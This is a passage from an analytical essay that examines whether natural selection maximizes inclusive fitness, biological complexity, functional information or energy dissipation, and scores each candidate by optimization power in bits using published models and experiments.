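Averaging inclusive fitness instead gives the opposite result. A cooperator's inclusive fitness is 1 − 1 + 0 × 3 = 0, and a defector's is 1, so the average rises from 0 to 1 as defection takes over. If the only possible outcomes were all cooperators and all defectors, and the baseline made them equally likely, selection would have 1 bit of optimization power under this ordering. The two averages move in opposite directions because inclusive fitness leaves out whatever an organism receives from its partner, so it doesn't count the loss of the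 benefits that cooperators gave each other.

*Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2014) gives the general result for Hamilton's model. The change in average inclusive fitness is proportional to (rb − c)², which is never negative. The change in average fecundity, the number of offspring actually produced, is proportional to (b − c)(rb − c), which can be negative. With a benefit b of 3 and a cost c of 1, fecundity falls when partners are unrelated (r = 0) but rises when they are full siblings (r = 1/2), because cooperation then spreads. Lehmann and Rousset prefer to call inclusive fitness in this model "fecundity as-if", partly because Hamilton had defined ordinary fitness as a count of offspring and this quantity isn't one.

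They also describe a case in which mean fitness can't serve as an ordering. If fitness counts the offspring that make it into the next generation, and the population size stays constant, mean fitness is always exactly 1, so all outcomes tie and score 0 bits.

A defender of inclusive fitness can correctly reply that the theory doesn't require the population to thrive. Each defector still does the best it can against the others, since defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. But this only ranks one organism's options while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, which is narrower than "evolution maximizes fitness" suggests. Game theorists call the highest-ranked option a best response. Lehmann and Rousset distinguish finding a best response from maximization in the strict sense, where a single function scores a behaviour regardless of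 what others do.

The distinction matters more when an organism's best option depends on what others do. In *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, the philosopher Cédric Paternotte (2020) considers a coordination game in which two organisms get 2 each if both play H, 1 each if both play L, and nothing if they differ. When partners are unrelated, H spreads only if more than a third of the population already plays it. A population that starts below a third ends up all L. Every member is then playing a best response, but gets half the fitness it would get if all played H. If populations were ranked by how many of their members are playing a best response, all L and all H would tie for first, and selection would get the maximum score for reaching either.

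### Effects that do not add up

The biologists Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness in 2010, and the dispute has been bitter. According to Birch, they argue that effects on fitness in real populations are unlikely to be exactly additive, and that an organism's own reproductive success gives exact predictions under a wider range of conditions than inclusive fitness does. They therefore see no reason to use the more complicated quantity.

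Alarm calls are an example of the problem. A bird that calls when it sees a hawk warns its neighbours, but it also gives away its own position, so it benefits less from the calls of others. The value of a call therefore depends on whether the recipient is also a caller, so there is no fixed benefit to count toward the calling bird's inclusive fitness.

Birch accepts all this for large differences in behaviour but argues that it doesn't matter for small ones. Suppose a full call is worth 3 to a silent neighbour but 2 less to a neighbour that also calls. Compare birds that call with some probability and mutants whose probability is higher by 0.01. The mutant gives a normal neighbour an extra 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. The correction for a neighbour that is also a mutant is only 0.01 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.0002, because it multiplies two tiny differences. If this correction is ignored, the effects add up again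 and Hamilton's rule applies.

Critics find this assumption suspiciously convenient. Birch answers that Hamilton had independent grounds, taken from Ronald Fisher, for thinking that complex adaptations come from small changes. Fisher compared a mutation to a random turn of a microscope's focus knob. A tiny turn has about an even chance of improving the image, but a large one will probably overshoot. The geneticist Allen Orr later found that the mutations that take over early in an adaptation, while the organism is still far from the optimum, tend to be much larger than Fisher thought, which would make the approximation least reliable at that stage.

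For a score, there is another difficulty. Birch's defence covers comparisons between a trait and a slightly different version of it, while optimization power requires a ranking of all the outcomes, including distant ones. One can try to build the full ranking by adding up the small steps, much as one can work out the height of a hill from its slope at every point. Lehmann and Rousset did this for a model of self-sacrifice. In their model an organism sacrifices itself with probability z, and an organism that hasn't done so reproduces more if its neighbour is altruistic. Fecundity is proportional to

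(1 − z)(1 + az′),

where z′ is the neighbour's probability of sacrifice and a is the strength of the benefit. The effects multiply, so they are not additive. Adding up the small steps gives a function that selection does climb:

log(1 − z) + r log(1 + az).

With a = 5 and r = ½, the function peaks at z = 0.2, and evolution stops there. Average fecundity would be highest at z = 0.4.

Suppose z could take eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the baseline made them equally likely. A population that settled at 0.2 would score 3.46 bits by the climbed function, because 0.2 ranks first. It would score 1.14 bits by average fecundity, because five of the eleven values do at least as well.

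The function that selection climbs ranks states of the whole population, as a score requires. But it isn't any organism's inclusive fitness, and Lehmann and Rousset could find no clear biological meaning for its two terms. Inclusive fitness gives the function's slope, which is zero at the top. The function becomes recognizable, as the benefit weighted by relatedness minus the cost, only when the effects of an organism's own behaviour and its neighbour's can be written as separate terms and added. They conclude that "organisms maximize inclusive fitness" is a fair description in that special case but unhelpful in general. They still regard the slope as valuable because it gives the direction of selection in all the cases they studied.

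Inclusive fitness still has defenders. In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, Levin and Grafen reanalysed formal models that had looked for inclusive fitness maximization without finding it, and they argue that those models had not used Hamilton's definition. They accept that counting offspring predicts gene-frequency change in a wider range of models. The two camps seem closer than their tone suggests, since Birch concedes the same point and defends inclusive fitness for a different purpose.

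### Which payoffs generalize

Organisms may only sometimes appear to maximize inclusive fitness, so Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, studied particular games to look for a quantity they always appear to maximize. As Paternotte describes the method, they worked out when selection spreads a behaviour and when a rational player with a given set of payoffs would choose it, then checked whether the conditions matched. In the additive prisoner's dilemma, the conditions match if the player maximizes its own payoff plus r times its partner's. With the same rule, they no longer match if two cooperators get a bonus.

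In 1979, Grafen proposed a different set of payoffs that works in both cases. Each payoff is a weighted average of what the player actually gets, with weight 1 − r, and what it would have got if its partner had chosen the same action, with weight r. Paternotte extends the result to every game with two players and two actions.

In the coordination game with a relatedness of ¼, selection spreads H when more than 2/9 of the population plays it. Grafen's payoffs give the same threshold, but with inclusive-fitness payoffs the threshold is still one third. If 30% of the population plays H, H therefore has a lower inclusive-fitness payoff than L, even though selection is replacing L with H.

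Paternotte argues that even Grafen's payoffs fail once there are three actions. In his example, organisms with two copies of a cooperative variant cooperate fully, those with one copy cooperate a little less, and those with none don't cooperate. With Grafen's payoffs, full cooperation is always a best response to itself. But whether selection favours full cooperators depends on relatedness. With r = ¼, they beat non-cooperators only when the variant makes up more than a third of the gene pool.

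This comparison doesn't seem quite fair. A population made up entirely of full cooperators is stable against the other two types at any relatedness, so on that point selection matches the rational player's choice. Relatedness affects how common the variant must be before full cooperation is advantageous, and Paternotte doesn't work out that threshold for Grafen's payoffs, though he did for the coordination game. The example doesn't refute the general claim, which remains unproven.

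Another version of Hamilton's rule holds without additivity. It replaces b and c with statistical measures of how well the partner's genes and the organism's own genes predict the organism's fitness. Samir Okasha objects that an organism can't be maximizing quantities it doesn't control. Paternotte replies that relatedness is also a population statistic, and biologists still include it in the payoffs. He may be right about the analogy with rational choice, but the new measures can change as the population changes, so an action could move up or down the ranking from one generation to the next while its physical effects stayed the same.

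### Fitness as prediction

*Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) changes what "fitness" measures, partly to answer the old charge that the concept is circular. It builds on a mathematical parallel between selection and learning. Bayes' theorem updates the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying it by how strongly the hypothesis predicted the new evidence, then rescaling. Selection updates a type of organism's share of the population by multiplying it by the type's fitness, then rescaling. The paper therefore treats each type as a hypothesis about the environment and defines its fitness as proportional to the likelihood, which is the probability of the current environment under that hypothesis.

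A type's long-run growth rate is then

ln α − H − D,

where α reflects how generous the environment is, H is its entropy, here a measure of how unpredictable it is, and D measures how far the type's predictions are from the true frequencies of environmental states. Only D differs between types, so the best predictor grows fastest. Bettencourt and colleagues go further and claim that selection maximizes the mutual information between population and environment, meaning how much one can learn about either from observing the other. They call this the governing principle of natural selection.

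The simplest example Bettencourt and colleagues give has two tasks and two environmental states. Organisms double in number when their task suits the state and halve when it doesn't. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that the share of the population on each task comes to match how often the corresponding state occurs, so if state 1 occurs 70% of the time, 70% of the population ends up on task 1. In deriving this, they put everyone on task 1 whenever state 1 occurs and everyone on task 0 otherwise.

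That can't happen if organisms pass their task on to their offspring and the states come at random. Over ten typical generations, a task-1 lineage doubles seven times and halves three times, while a task-0 lineage does the reverse, so task 1 takes over completely. Task 1 is the better predictor, but a population with only one type carries no information about the environment's state. Ranking the two types by predictive accuracy would give this result 1 bit of optimization if each was equally likely to win, while ranking populations by mutual information would give it 0.

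In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner takes the place of the environment. Bettencourt and colleagues derive a condition for cooperation that resembles Hamilton's rule, in which r measures how much more likely a partner is to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. They acknowledge that the information between partners falls to zero at full cooperation, because there is no uncertainty left to explain. It is also zero at full defection. Ranking populations by information therefore puts both last, although the cooperating population has three times the mean fitness of the defecting one.

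The parallel with Bayes' theorem is exact only for pure selection among asexual organisms with a single set of genes. The long-run averages also depend on the environment's statistics staying the same, which is hard to guarantee when the environment consists of other evolving organisms.

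## The view that evolution optimizes complexity

Life began with single cells and now includes elephants and oak trees. Rankings by gene copies or inclusive fitness don't measure this change, since a bacterium can do as well as an elephant on either. According to Rappeport and Nitzan's *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025), early writers on evolution tended to assume that lineages grow more complex as they adapt. Some scientists still think that a trend toward complexity is close to a law of nature. Others think that evolution has no such tendency and that complex organisms like elephants are a side effect. Part of the disagreement is about what complexity is.

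### Four measures of complexity

At least four measures go by the name:

- the number of different kinds of parts an organism has, such as cell types, an approach associated with the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea;
- the length of its genome;
- the amount of information its genome holds about its environment;
- functional information, which is minus the base-two logarithm of the fraction of configurations that perform a named function at least as well as a given level.

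Genome length is the easiest measure of complexity to obtain but the least convincing, because an onion's genome is about five times as long as a human's. Biologists call this mismatch the C-value paradox, and part of the explanation is that much DNA has no known function.

The other measures can also disagree. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen, Griffin and colleagues, 2007) compares a fertilized egg, the adult it grows into, and the same adult after death. All three contain the same genome, so their genome length is equal, but the egg has the fewest cell types and only the living adult has any complex behaviour.

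These measures rank organisms, but optimization power requires a ranking of whole outcomes. One could rank outcomes by the complexity of their most complex organism or by the average complexity of all their organisms. Suppose elephants evolve in a world of bacteria while the bacteria each lose a few genes. The world then ranks higher by its most complex organism but lower by the average, because bacteria vastly outnumber elephants. The familiar story of progress from microbes to mammals is about the most complex organism.

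### Functional information as optimization power

Hazen and colleagues took functional information from earlier work by one of them, the biologist Jack Szostak. They define it as

I(E) = −log₂ F(E),

where E is a level of performance at some function and F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. This is the formula for optimization power, with the function as the ordering and all configurations equally likely. They add that the formula extends easily to unequal probabilities, which would allow other baselines.

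One of their examples is a ten-letter message that must bring the fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would work, including FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN. A working message therefore has about 37 bits of functional information (the paper gives 36, apparently by mistake).

A molecule that performs a function better than another has at least as much functional information, so ranking molecules by functional information amounts to ranking them by performance. Someone who says that evolution maximizes functional information still has to name the function.

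Experiments on molecules give some idea of the numbers. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and many work by binding to a particular smaller molecule. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made about 6 trillion random proteins, each 80 amino acids long, and selected those that bound to ATP, a molecule cells use to carry energy. They found four new ATP-binding proteins, which seemed unrelated to one another or to any known protein.

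From this, the experimenters estimated that about one random protein in 100 billion has any given activity of this kind (Brem 2001, *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*). Binding ATP then corresponds to log₂(10¹¹), or about 36.5 bits. The estimate is rough. Four successes in 6 trillion would by themselves give about 40 bits, so the published estimate presumably allows for binders that the experiment missed. Brem also points out that the RNA strand attached to each protein seemed to help the early binders, so 100 billion proteins on their own might not include one that works.

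For comparison, an 80-amino-acid protein could score up to 346 bits, if only one sequence in the whole space would do.

RNA is a chemical relative of DNA that can fold up and bind other molecules. In *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004) compared eleven RNAs that bind GTP, a molecule similar to ATP. Hazen and colleagues summarize the result as about 10 more bits for each tenfold increase in binding strength, so RNAs that bind ten times as tightly are about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. According to *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, the strongest binder of the eleven bound GTP almost 900 times as strongly as the weakest. At 10 bits per tenfold increase, that is a difference of about 29 bits.

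The number of bits depends on both the molecule and the function. One of the rare proteins that bind ATP would still score 0 bits for binding sugar if it couldn't bind sugar at all, because every other protein does at least as well. If no possible protein could perform the function, the score would be undefined.

Even a computer program whose every instruction is known has no single obvious function. Hazen and colleagues generated ten million random programs in Avida, a system in which small programs can copy themselves and evolve, and tested them on logic and arithmetic. They considered ranking the programs by how often each performed one particular task, how many tasks it performed in total, and how many different tasks it could do. They remarked that natural systems have no unique measure of function either.

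The uniform baseline is also a choice. Evolution usually modifies a protein that already works rather than building one from a random sequence, and a protein that binds GTP might be only a few mutations away from binding ATP. If the baseline were instead what mutation and drift would do to the existing protein, the same ATP binder could score far less than 36.5 bits.

### Information about the environment

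Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, measured complexity by how much information a genome holds about the environment it evolved in. They start by lining up the genomes of a well-adapted population. If every organism has the same letter at some position, mutations there are probably harmful, so the letter reflects something that the environment requires. If all four letters are equally common there, the position holds no information. In bits, a position in DNA contributes

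2 − H,

where H is the entropy of the letters at that position, which is 0 when they are all the same and 2 when all four are equally common. Adding up the positions gives the genome's complexity, apart from a correction for positions that affect one another.

This solves the onion's problem, because DNA that can change freely adds nothing to complexity. It also makes complexity depend on the environment. Adami and colleagues say that a bacterium that causes respiratory disease has a complexity of nearly a million base pairs in a human nose, and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive there.

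They ran their experiment in Avida, filling a grid with 3,600 self-copying programs. Each program was exactly 100 instructions long, with 28 possible instructions at each position. Each instruction had a 1% chance of being miscopied. Programs that performed certain calculations got more processing time, so they could copy themselves faster. Complexity rose over thousands of generations, although the estimates were briefly too high after each successful innovation, when harmless instructions spread along with the useful ones.

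To study one innovation closely, Adami and colleagues took the dominant programs from before and after it, made mutants of each with up to eight changes, and recorded how many were at least as fit as the original. From these results they extrapolated to changes at all 100 positions, and estimated the complexity at 49.4 instructions before the innovation and 55.0 after it.

This more careful estimate is also a measure of optimization power. It is minus the base-28 logarithm of the fraction of all 100-instruction programs that are at least as fit as the one under study. Programs are ranked by fitness in that environment, and the baseline is a random program. In bits, the program's optimization power rose from about 237 to about 264, a gain of 27. The gain depends heavily on the extrapolation, though. When Adami and colleagues counted only mutants that were exactly as fit, and left out fitter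 ones, it fell to about 14 bits.

They also argue that complexity must rise, or at least can't fall, in a large asexual population with a fixed environment and fixed genome length. Once the population has reached equilibrium, every position that can vary harmlessly already does. Selection then removes mutations that spoil a useful position, because they lower fitness, and keeps mutations that raise fitness, which add information. They compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that creates order by letting only certain molecules through a door.

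This argument seems to overlook shortcuts. Suppose a program needs 60 of its 100 instructions, and a mutant does the same work with 50 and copies itself faster. The mutant will take over, ten positions will become free to vary, and the number of conserved positions will fall from 60 to 50 even though the environment hasn't changed. The measure based on the fraction of all programs that are at least as fit can't fall this way, because every program at least as fit as the mutant is also at least as fit as its predecessor. But that measure rises by definition whenever fitness rises, and it has little to do with complexity in the ordinary sense.

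Adami and colleagues list several other ways for complexity to fall or stay low. Simple environments produce simple genomes, sexual reproduction can let harmful mutations build up, and a change of environment can make existing genes useless. *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, an earlier paper on the same measure, says that a change of environment generally reduces complexity.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) raises a different objection, that the measure may pick up features of the environment that don't affect fitness. For example, if mutation produces one letter far more often than the others, that letter will become common even without selection, and the position will seem to hold information.

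### The law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues (2023) make the most ambitious case for a general trend. They propose, as a new law of nature, that the functional information of a system will increase if many different configurations of it undergo selection for one or more functions. They mean the law to apply to stars and minerals as well as organisms.

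The early universe had mostly hydrogen and helium, and stars have since made more than 100 elements. There were about 20 kinds of minerals at first, and Earth now has more than 5,900. In both cases, as in life, many components can combine in a huge number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations last longer than others. Wong and colleagues count persistence as a function, so they regard a crystal that resists decay as having passed a kind of selection.

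For living things, they add a reason to expect the trend to continue. Organisms compete with other organisms that are also evolving, as viruses and cells have done for billions of years. A cell that must resist a new virus still has to do everything it did before. Each added requirement reduces the fraction of possible cells that meet them all, so functional information rises. This is a better argument than pointing to complex organisms such as elephants, because it doesn't depend on choosing one function.

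Biologists have objected that minerals can't evolve, because evolution in the relevant sense happens only in biology. Wong and colleagues reply that Darwinian selection is one case of something more general. But the law has problems even if they are right about minerals.

The view that evolution optimizes complexity comes close to being true by definition. If selection keeps whatever performs a function better, then the survivors perform it better, and the fraction of configurations that do at least as well can't be larger than before. If the function is defined as whatever selection favoured, then configurations are ranked by the outcome itself, so a high score is unsurprising.

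The law also isn't guaranteed to hold. When variants outcompete one another in a cycle, performance at any fixed function must eventually return to where it began, even though selection operates the whole time.

Another problem is that functional information can rise without any improvement in function. Wong and colleagues say that it can rise because selection requires better performance or because the number of possible configurations grows. Suppose only one ten-unit RNA performs some function. With four kinds of unit available, it scores 20 bits. If four more kinds become available and none of the new combinations works as well, the unchanged molecule scores 30 bits.

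Wong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most systems of interest, because that would require knowing how well every possible configuration performs. They do suggest a test on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Graphene, a form of carbon, could store hydrogen there and so help maintain the methane atmosphere that supplies the ingredients for graphene. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for it. But chemists have already grown graphene from acetylene, which Titan has, so finding it there wouldn't by itself be evidence of selection for storing hydrogen.

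### Spreading away from a minimum

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that animals as complex as elephants could evolve without evolution favouring complexity. In his account, life began about as simple as a living thing can be, so it had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler. He compared this to a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall. The drunkard can't go through the wall, so sooner or later he will be farther from it, even though he isn't trying to get away.

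This undirected spread can serve as a baseline. Suppose 1,000 independent lineages start with a complexity of 0, the minimum, and each takes 100 steps. Each step raises or lowers a lineage's complexity by 1 with equal probability, except that a lineage at 0 can only go up. The table gives scores for three possible observations at the end.

| What decides the ranking | Observed value | Chance of at least that value | Score |
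|---|---|---|---|
| One lineage chosen in advance | 30 | 0.35% | 8.2 bits |
| The most complex of the 1,000 | 30 | 97% | 0.04 bits |
| The average of the 1,000 | 8 | about 41% | 1.3 bits |

A complexity of 30 is remarkable for one particular lineage, but at least one of 1,000 lineages will very likely reach it. So evolution scores almost zero for producing at least one very complex organism. The average also rises, from 0 to about 8, because of the floor. A rise larger than the floor can explain would be much better evidence of a trend. An average of 9 sounds less impressive than a maximum of 30, but it would score more than 20 bits.

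Real lineages share ancestors and split or go extinct at different times, so the true numbers would differ. Nobody knows the size of a typical step. But the general point doesn't depend on these details, and I think anyone who cites humans or elephants as evidence that evolution optimizes complexity has to answer it.

Unlike drift, this baseline can include selection. Selection may cause every one of the drunkard's steps, favouring more complexity in one lineage and less in another, as long as it favours neither overall. Evolution can therefore get a low score even if selection built the elephant's eye. If the baseline were drift alone, with no selection to preserve anything useful, an elephant would get an enormous score. Gould's argument counts against complexity as a general target of evolution, but not against selection's power to build complex things.

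McShea called a trend "passive" if it comes from spreading away from a boundary, and "driven" if lineages tend to go up wherever they are. He used several tests to tell them apart:

- Under a driven trend, the minimum should eventually rise too. Under a passive one, simple organisms remain.
- Comparing ancestors with their descendants, away from the minimum, should reveal more increases than decreases if the trend is driven, and about equal numbers if it is passive.
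- A group of related lineages that lives far above the minimum should spread about evenly up and down if the trend is passive. A driven trend should skew it upward, like the whole.

Bacteria are still very numerous, which seems to count against a strongly driven trend toward complexity. But this evidence isn't decisive, because a weak upward tendency can take a long time to raise the minimum level of complexity, and simple organisms can evolve from complex ones.

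The ancestor-descendant comparison is the easiest to turn into a score. Suppose 60 out of 100 independent comparisons show an increase in complexity. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance of at least 60 increases would be 2.8%, so the result scores 5.1 bits. That 2.8% is the p-value of a test for a driven trend. When the baseline is undirected change, optimization power is therefore minus the base-two logarithm of the test's p-value.

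McShea's results were inconclusive. Adami and colleagues report that he found some evidence of a trend in certain kinds of structural and functional complexity, and they quote him as writing, "Something may be increasing. But is it complexity?"

### When simpler organisms win

Some lineages have become simpler. Parasites, for example, are often simpler than their free-living relatives. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, has a genome of about 640,000 base pairs, while its relative *E. coli* has about 4.6 million. It makes amino acids that aphids can't get from plant sap, and in return it lives in a sheltered environment where many of its ancestors' genes would be useless. Its lineage has done well by number of descendants, even though its genome has shrunk a great deal.

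Selection may not have favoured every loss. Rappeport and Nitzan distinguish two standard explanations for declining complexity. Complex structures may use resources that organisms could put to other uses if they lost those structures, or mutations may degrade whatever selection doesn't preserve. The second explanation is plausible for much of *Buchnera*'s loss. Only a small number of the bacteria pass from a mother aphid to her offspring, so drift is strong and even slightly harmful deletions can persist. The shrinking of RNA molecules in Sol Spiegelman's test-tube experiment is a clearer case of selection for shortness.

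The proposed law of functional information can accommodate *Buchnera* too. Wong and colleagues say that a shrinking genome may lose some functions while gaining functional information for the function under selection. This is consistent with their definition, but it means the law can hold while organisms become simpler in almost every other sense.

*Fitness and Overfitness* adds another reason why complexity might not be an advantage. It uses the same parallel between selection and Bayesian learning that Bettencourt and colleagues used to redefine fitness. A statistical model with too many adjustable parameters can overfit, which means it fits accidental features of its data and then makes bad predictions. Rappeport and Nitzan suggest that organisms can have the same problem.

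In their main simulations, each type of organism is a rule that turns three environmental cues into three traits. An organism's complexity is the number of adjustable parameters in its rule. The environment has an ideal rule with its own number of parameters, and a type's fitness depends on how close its traits come to those the ideal rule produces, with some random noise. Each level of complexity starts with 2,000 types, all equally common. No new types appear after that, so selection can only change the shares of existing types.

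In any single generation, the fittest type usually came from the most complex group, but the group that won in the end usually had the same complexity as the environment. The complex groups were so varied that they nearly always included a type that happened to suit the latest cues and noise, but a different type did so in the next generation. The groups that were too simple had no type that could match the ideal rule.

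Simpler types had an advantage at the beginning because their average fitness was higher and the best complex types were still too rare to make much difference. If the environment's ideal rule changed often enough, the complex groups kept having to start again, and simpler types could stay ahead permanently. The study found that selection favours matching the environment's complexity when the environment is stable, and something simpler when it changes quickly.

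Suppose there are nine possible levels of complexity, all equally likely under the baseline, and the environment's level is 5. If selection settles on level 5, it scores 0.85 bits whether more complex or simpler outcomes rank higher, because in either ranking five of the nine levels do at least as well. When outcomes rank by how well they match the environment, it scores 3.17 bits. In an environment at level 9, the same process would score 3.17 bits for complexity too, and someone who studied only that environment might conclude that selection optimizes complexity.

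The result may depend partly on the lack of mutation. A rule with nine parameters could imitate a rule with five by setting the other four close to zero, but a random sample of 2,000 rules is unlikely to contain one that does so and also gets the first five right. Mutation and further selection might find it. Rappeport and Nitzan also leave out cases where a type's fitness depends on which other types are common, which excludes arms races. In an arms race, the environment consists partly of other evolving organisms and can become more complex as they do, so selection for matching the environment might push complexity upward.

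## The view that evolution optimizes energy dissipation

Living things take in usable energy and give off heat. Since the 1920s, several scientists have argued that natural selection increases this flow of energy, and some have concluded that increasing it is evolution's purpose. The quantity they most often name is entropy production, the rate at which a system turns usable energy into waste heat and disorder. For heat, this rate is divided by temperature, so a 100-watt electric heater in a room at 300 kelvin (27 °C) produces entropy at a third of a watt per kelvin.

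The literature is confusing because works that cite one another as support often concern different quantities. For example, moss can capture more energy than the bare rock it grows on without producing entropy much faster. Similarly, a formula for the least heat a bacterium must give off doesn't imply that bacteria give off as much heat as they can.

### Lotka and the flow of energy

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka started from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that organisms compete for available energy, meaning energy that can still do work. Selection favours organisms good at capturing this energy and using it to preserve their species. If all of it is already in use, a better competitor only diverts energy from the others, but if some is unused, organisms that can tap it will spread and the total flow of energy through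 living things will rise.

The flow of energy can rise even if the amount of living matter doesn't. Lotka's example was American farming, which at the time could feed about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year, the fields would hold no more plants at any moment, but they could feed twice as many people, and twice as much energy would pass through the system.

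Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to maximize this flow "so far as compatible with the constraints", provided there is unused energy and unused matter for building organisms. He didn't think the conclusion automatically applied to evolution, because selection can only work on the variants that arise, though he thought suitable ones would probably arise sooner or later. He also admitted that nobody had yet established what "compatible with the constraints" meant. This is a serious problem for scoring evolution's optimization power, because almost any outcome is the maximum under some list of constraints.

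Before publication, Lotka read a book by J. Johnstone, who argued nearly the reverse, that life slows the increase of entropy. Johnstone's reasons were that plants store energy that would otherwise have become heat at once, and that selection eliminates wasteful activity in animals. Lotka replied that the first animals in a world of plants must have sped up dissipation. But he agreed that when energy is limited, the organisms that use it most economically have the advantage.

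Lotka's principle turns into maximum entropy production only under rather strict extra conditions, and under a different set it turns into minimum entropy production (Sciubba 2011, *What did Lotka really say?*). The biologist Leigh Van Valen, in *Energy and Evolution*, proposed another quantity, the energy that organisms use for growth and reproduction. Suppose two strains of bacteria each take in 100 units of energy. The first puts 50 into growth and the second puts in 30, and both give off the rest as heat. The strains tie on energy flow, which is Lotka's measure, but the first ranks higher on Van Valen's measure and the second on heat given off.

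Bettencourt writes in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. That seems too strong, because physics requires organisms to get energy but doesn't guarantee that the ones that get more will leave more descendants. An animal that hunts all day may capture more energy than one that rests and still raise fewer young, because it uses the surplus on hunting.

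### Energy gradients and the temperature of forests

In *Life as a Manifestation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Schneider and Kay (1994) proposed that a system pushed away from equilibrium by a gradient, such as a difference in temperature or pressure, will use every available means to counter that gradient. They called this a restatement of the second law, whose familiar version is that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls.

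This view's model case is a thin layer of fluid heated from below. While the temperature difference is small, heat passes from molecule to molecule. Past a critical difference, the fluid organizes itself into rolling cells that carry heat upward much faster. A toy made of two soda bottles behaves similarly. The upper bottle takes about six minutes to drain into the lower one, but only about 11 seconds if someone twists the bottles to start a whirlpool. On this view, life is another organized structure that reduces a gradient, the one that sunlight creates on Earth.

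Schneider and Kay state that even the heated fluid doesn't obey a principle of maximum entropy production. They distinguish dissipating energy, which means moving it through a system, from degrading it, which means destroying its ability to do work. They claim that ecosystems degrade more energy as they mature.

Proponents' best evidence comes from aircraft that measured surface temperatures over a research forest in Oregon. A rock quarry was at 50.7 °C, and 62% of the solar energy it absorbed went into heating, evaporation and storage instead of returning as radiation. A 400-year-old stand of Douglas fir was at 24.7 °C, and the share was 90%. Younger forests fell in between.

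One can estimate entropy production from these figures by treating the absorbed sunlight as heat at the temperature of the surface. The quarry then produces about 2.1 watts per kelvin per square metre, and the old forest about 3.2. Most of the difference comes from the forest absorbing 40% more sunlight, and its lower temperature adds only about 9%. A lifeless black car park that absorbed as much sunlight as the forest and heated up to 60 °C would produce about 2.8.

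The forests also don't show natural selection. A clearing becomes an old forest because trees grow and some species replace others, whereas selection changes how common inherited variants are. Schneider and Kay think that the two processes follow the same strategy, but surface temperatures can't show that. Their other main case, a Florida marsh that a power station had warmed by about 6 °C, has the same limitation. Energy flows there were about a fifth lower than in a similar unheated marsh, and the mass of living things about a third lower. This suggests that the heat harmed the marsh, which almost any theory would predict.

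Many gradients persist, which is hard to reconcile with the general principle. A log could release a great deal of energy by burning, but it can lie in dry air for decades because nothing ignites it. Schneider and Kay call their law necessary but not sufficient for life, and they count survival as an equally important imperative.

### Dewar's derivation of maximum entropy production

In the 1970s Garth Paltridge suggested that the atmosphere and oceans carry heat from the tropics toward the poles at close to the rate that maximizes entropy production. Dewar (2003) tried to derive such a maximum from general principles in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem, maximum entropy production*.

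He used an imaginary planet with two zones to show why entropy production has a maximum. The tropical zone receives all the sunlight, some heat flows to the polar zone, and both radiate energy to space. The heat flow produces no entropy if it is zero. It also produces none if it carries half the incoming energy to the polar zone, because the two zones are then equally warm. Entropy production peaks in between, when about 20% of the incoming energy flows to the polar zone.

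For the derivation, Dewar considered every microscopic path that a system's particles could take over a stretch of time τ. Following the physicist Edwin Jaynes, he chose the probabilities that assume as little as possible beyond the known constraints. For a steady system that exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings, the probability of a path is then proportional to

exp(τσ/2k),

apart from a factor for how the path begins and ends. Here σ is the path's average rate of entropy production and k is Boltzmann's constant, the natural unit of entropy. A path that produces an entropy of 10k is about 22,000 times as likely as the same path run backwards.

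To get from there to a maximum, Dewar ignored fluctuations around the average behaviour and assumed that the number of possible paths increases with entropy production. Under these assumptions, the behaviour that the most paths can realize is the one that produces entropy fastest, given the constraints.

*Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) argues that the analysis underlying all of Dewar's results has a fundamental problem. It also reports two earlier objections. One is that the proper assumption leads to *minimum* entropy production. The other comes from Grinstein and Linsker, who found that Dewar derived some related results using approximations outside their valid range.

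Dewar defends the method by arguing that a wrong prediction is informative, because it reveals a constraint that nobody had taken into account. That is a reasonable attitude to a method of prediction, but it makes the principle hard to test, since one can blame any failure on a missing constraint.

The maximum also leaves out most of Earth's entropy production, which comes from turning sunlight into heat. For the climate, Dewar applies the principle only to material processes such as the transport of heat by air and water. His result applies even less to evolution, because it is for steady states, and a biosphere that keeps acquiring new kinds of organisms isn't in one. He suggests that the method might apply to biological populations if conservation laws govern the quantities that describe them, but he doesn't carry this out.

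### The heat that copying requires

In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), the physicist Jeremy England calculated the minimum heat something must release to copy itself. He started from a rule relating the heat a process releases to how likely the process is to run backwards. Two bacteria almost never turn back into one bacterium and its food, so making the second one must produce a lot of entropy.

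For a replicator that grows at rate g and decays at rate δ, the result, as given in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024), is

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ),

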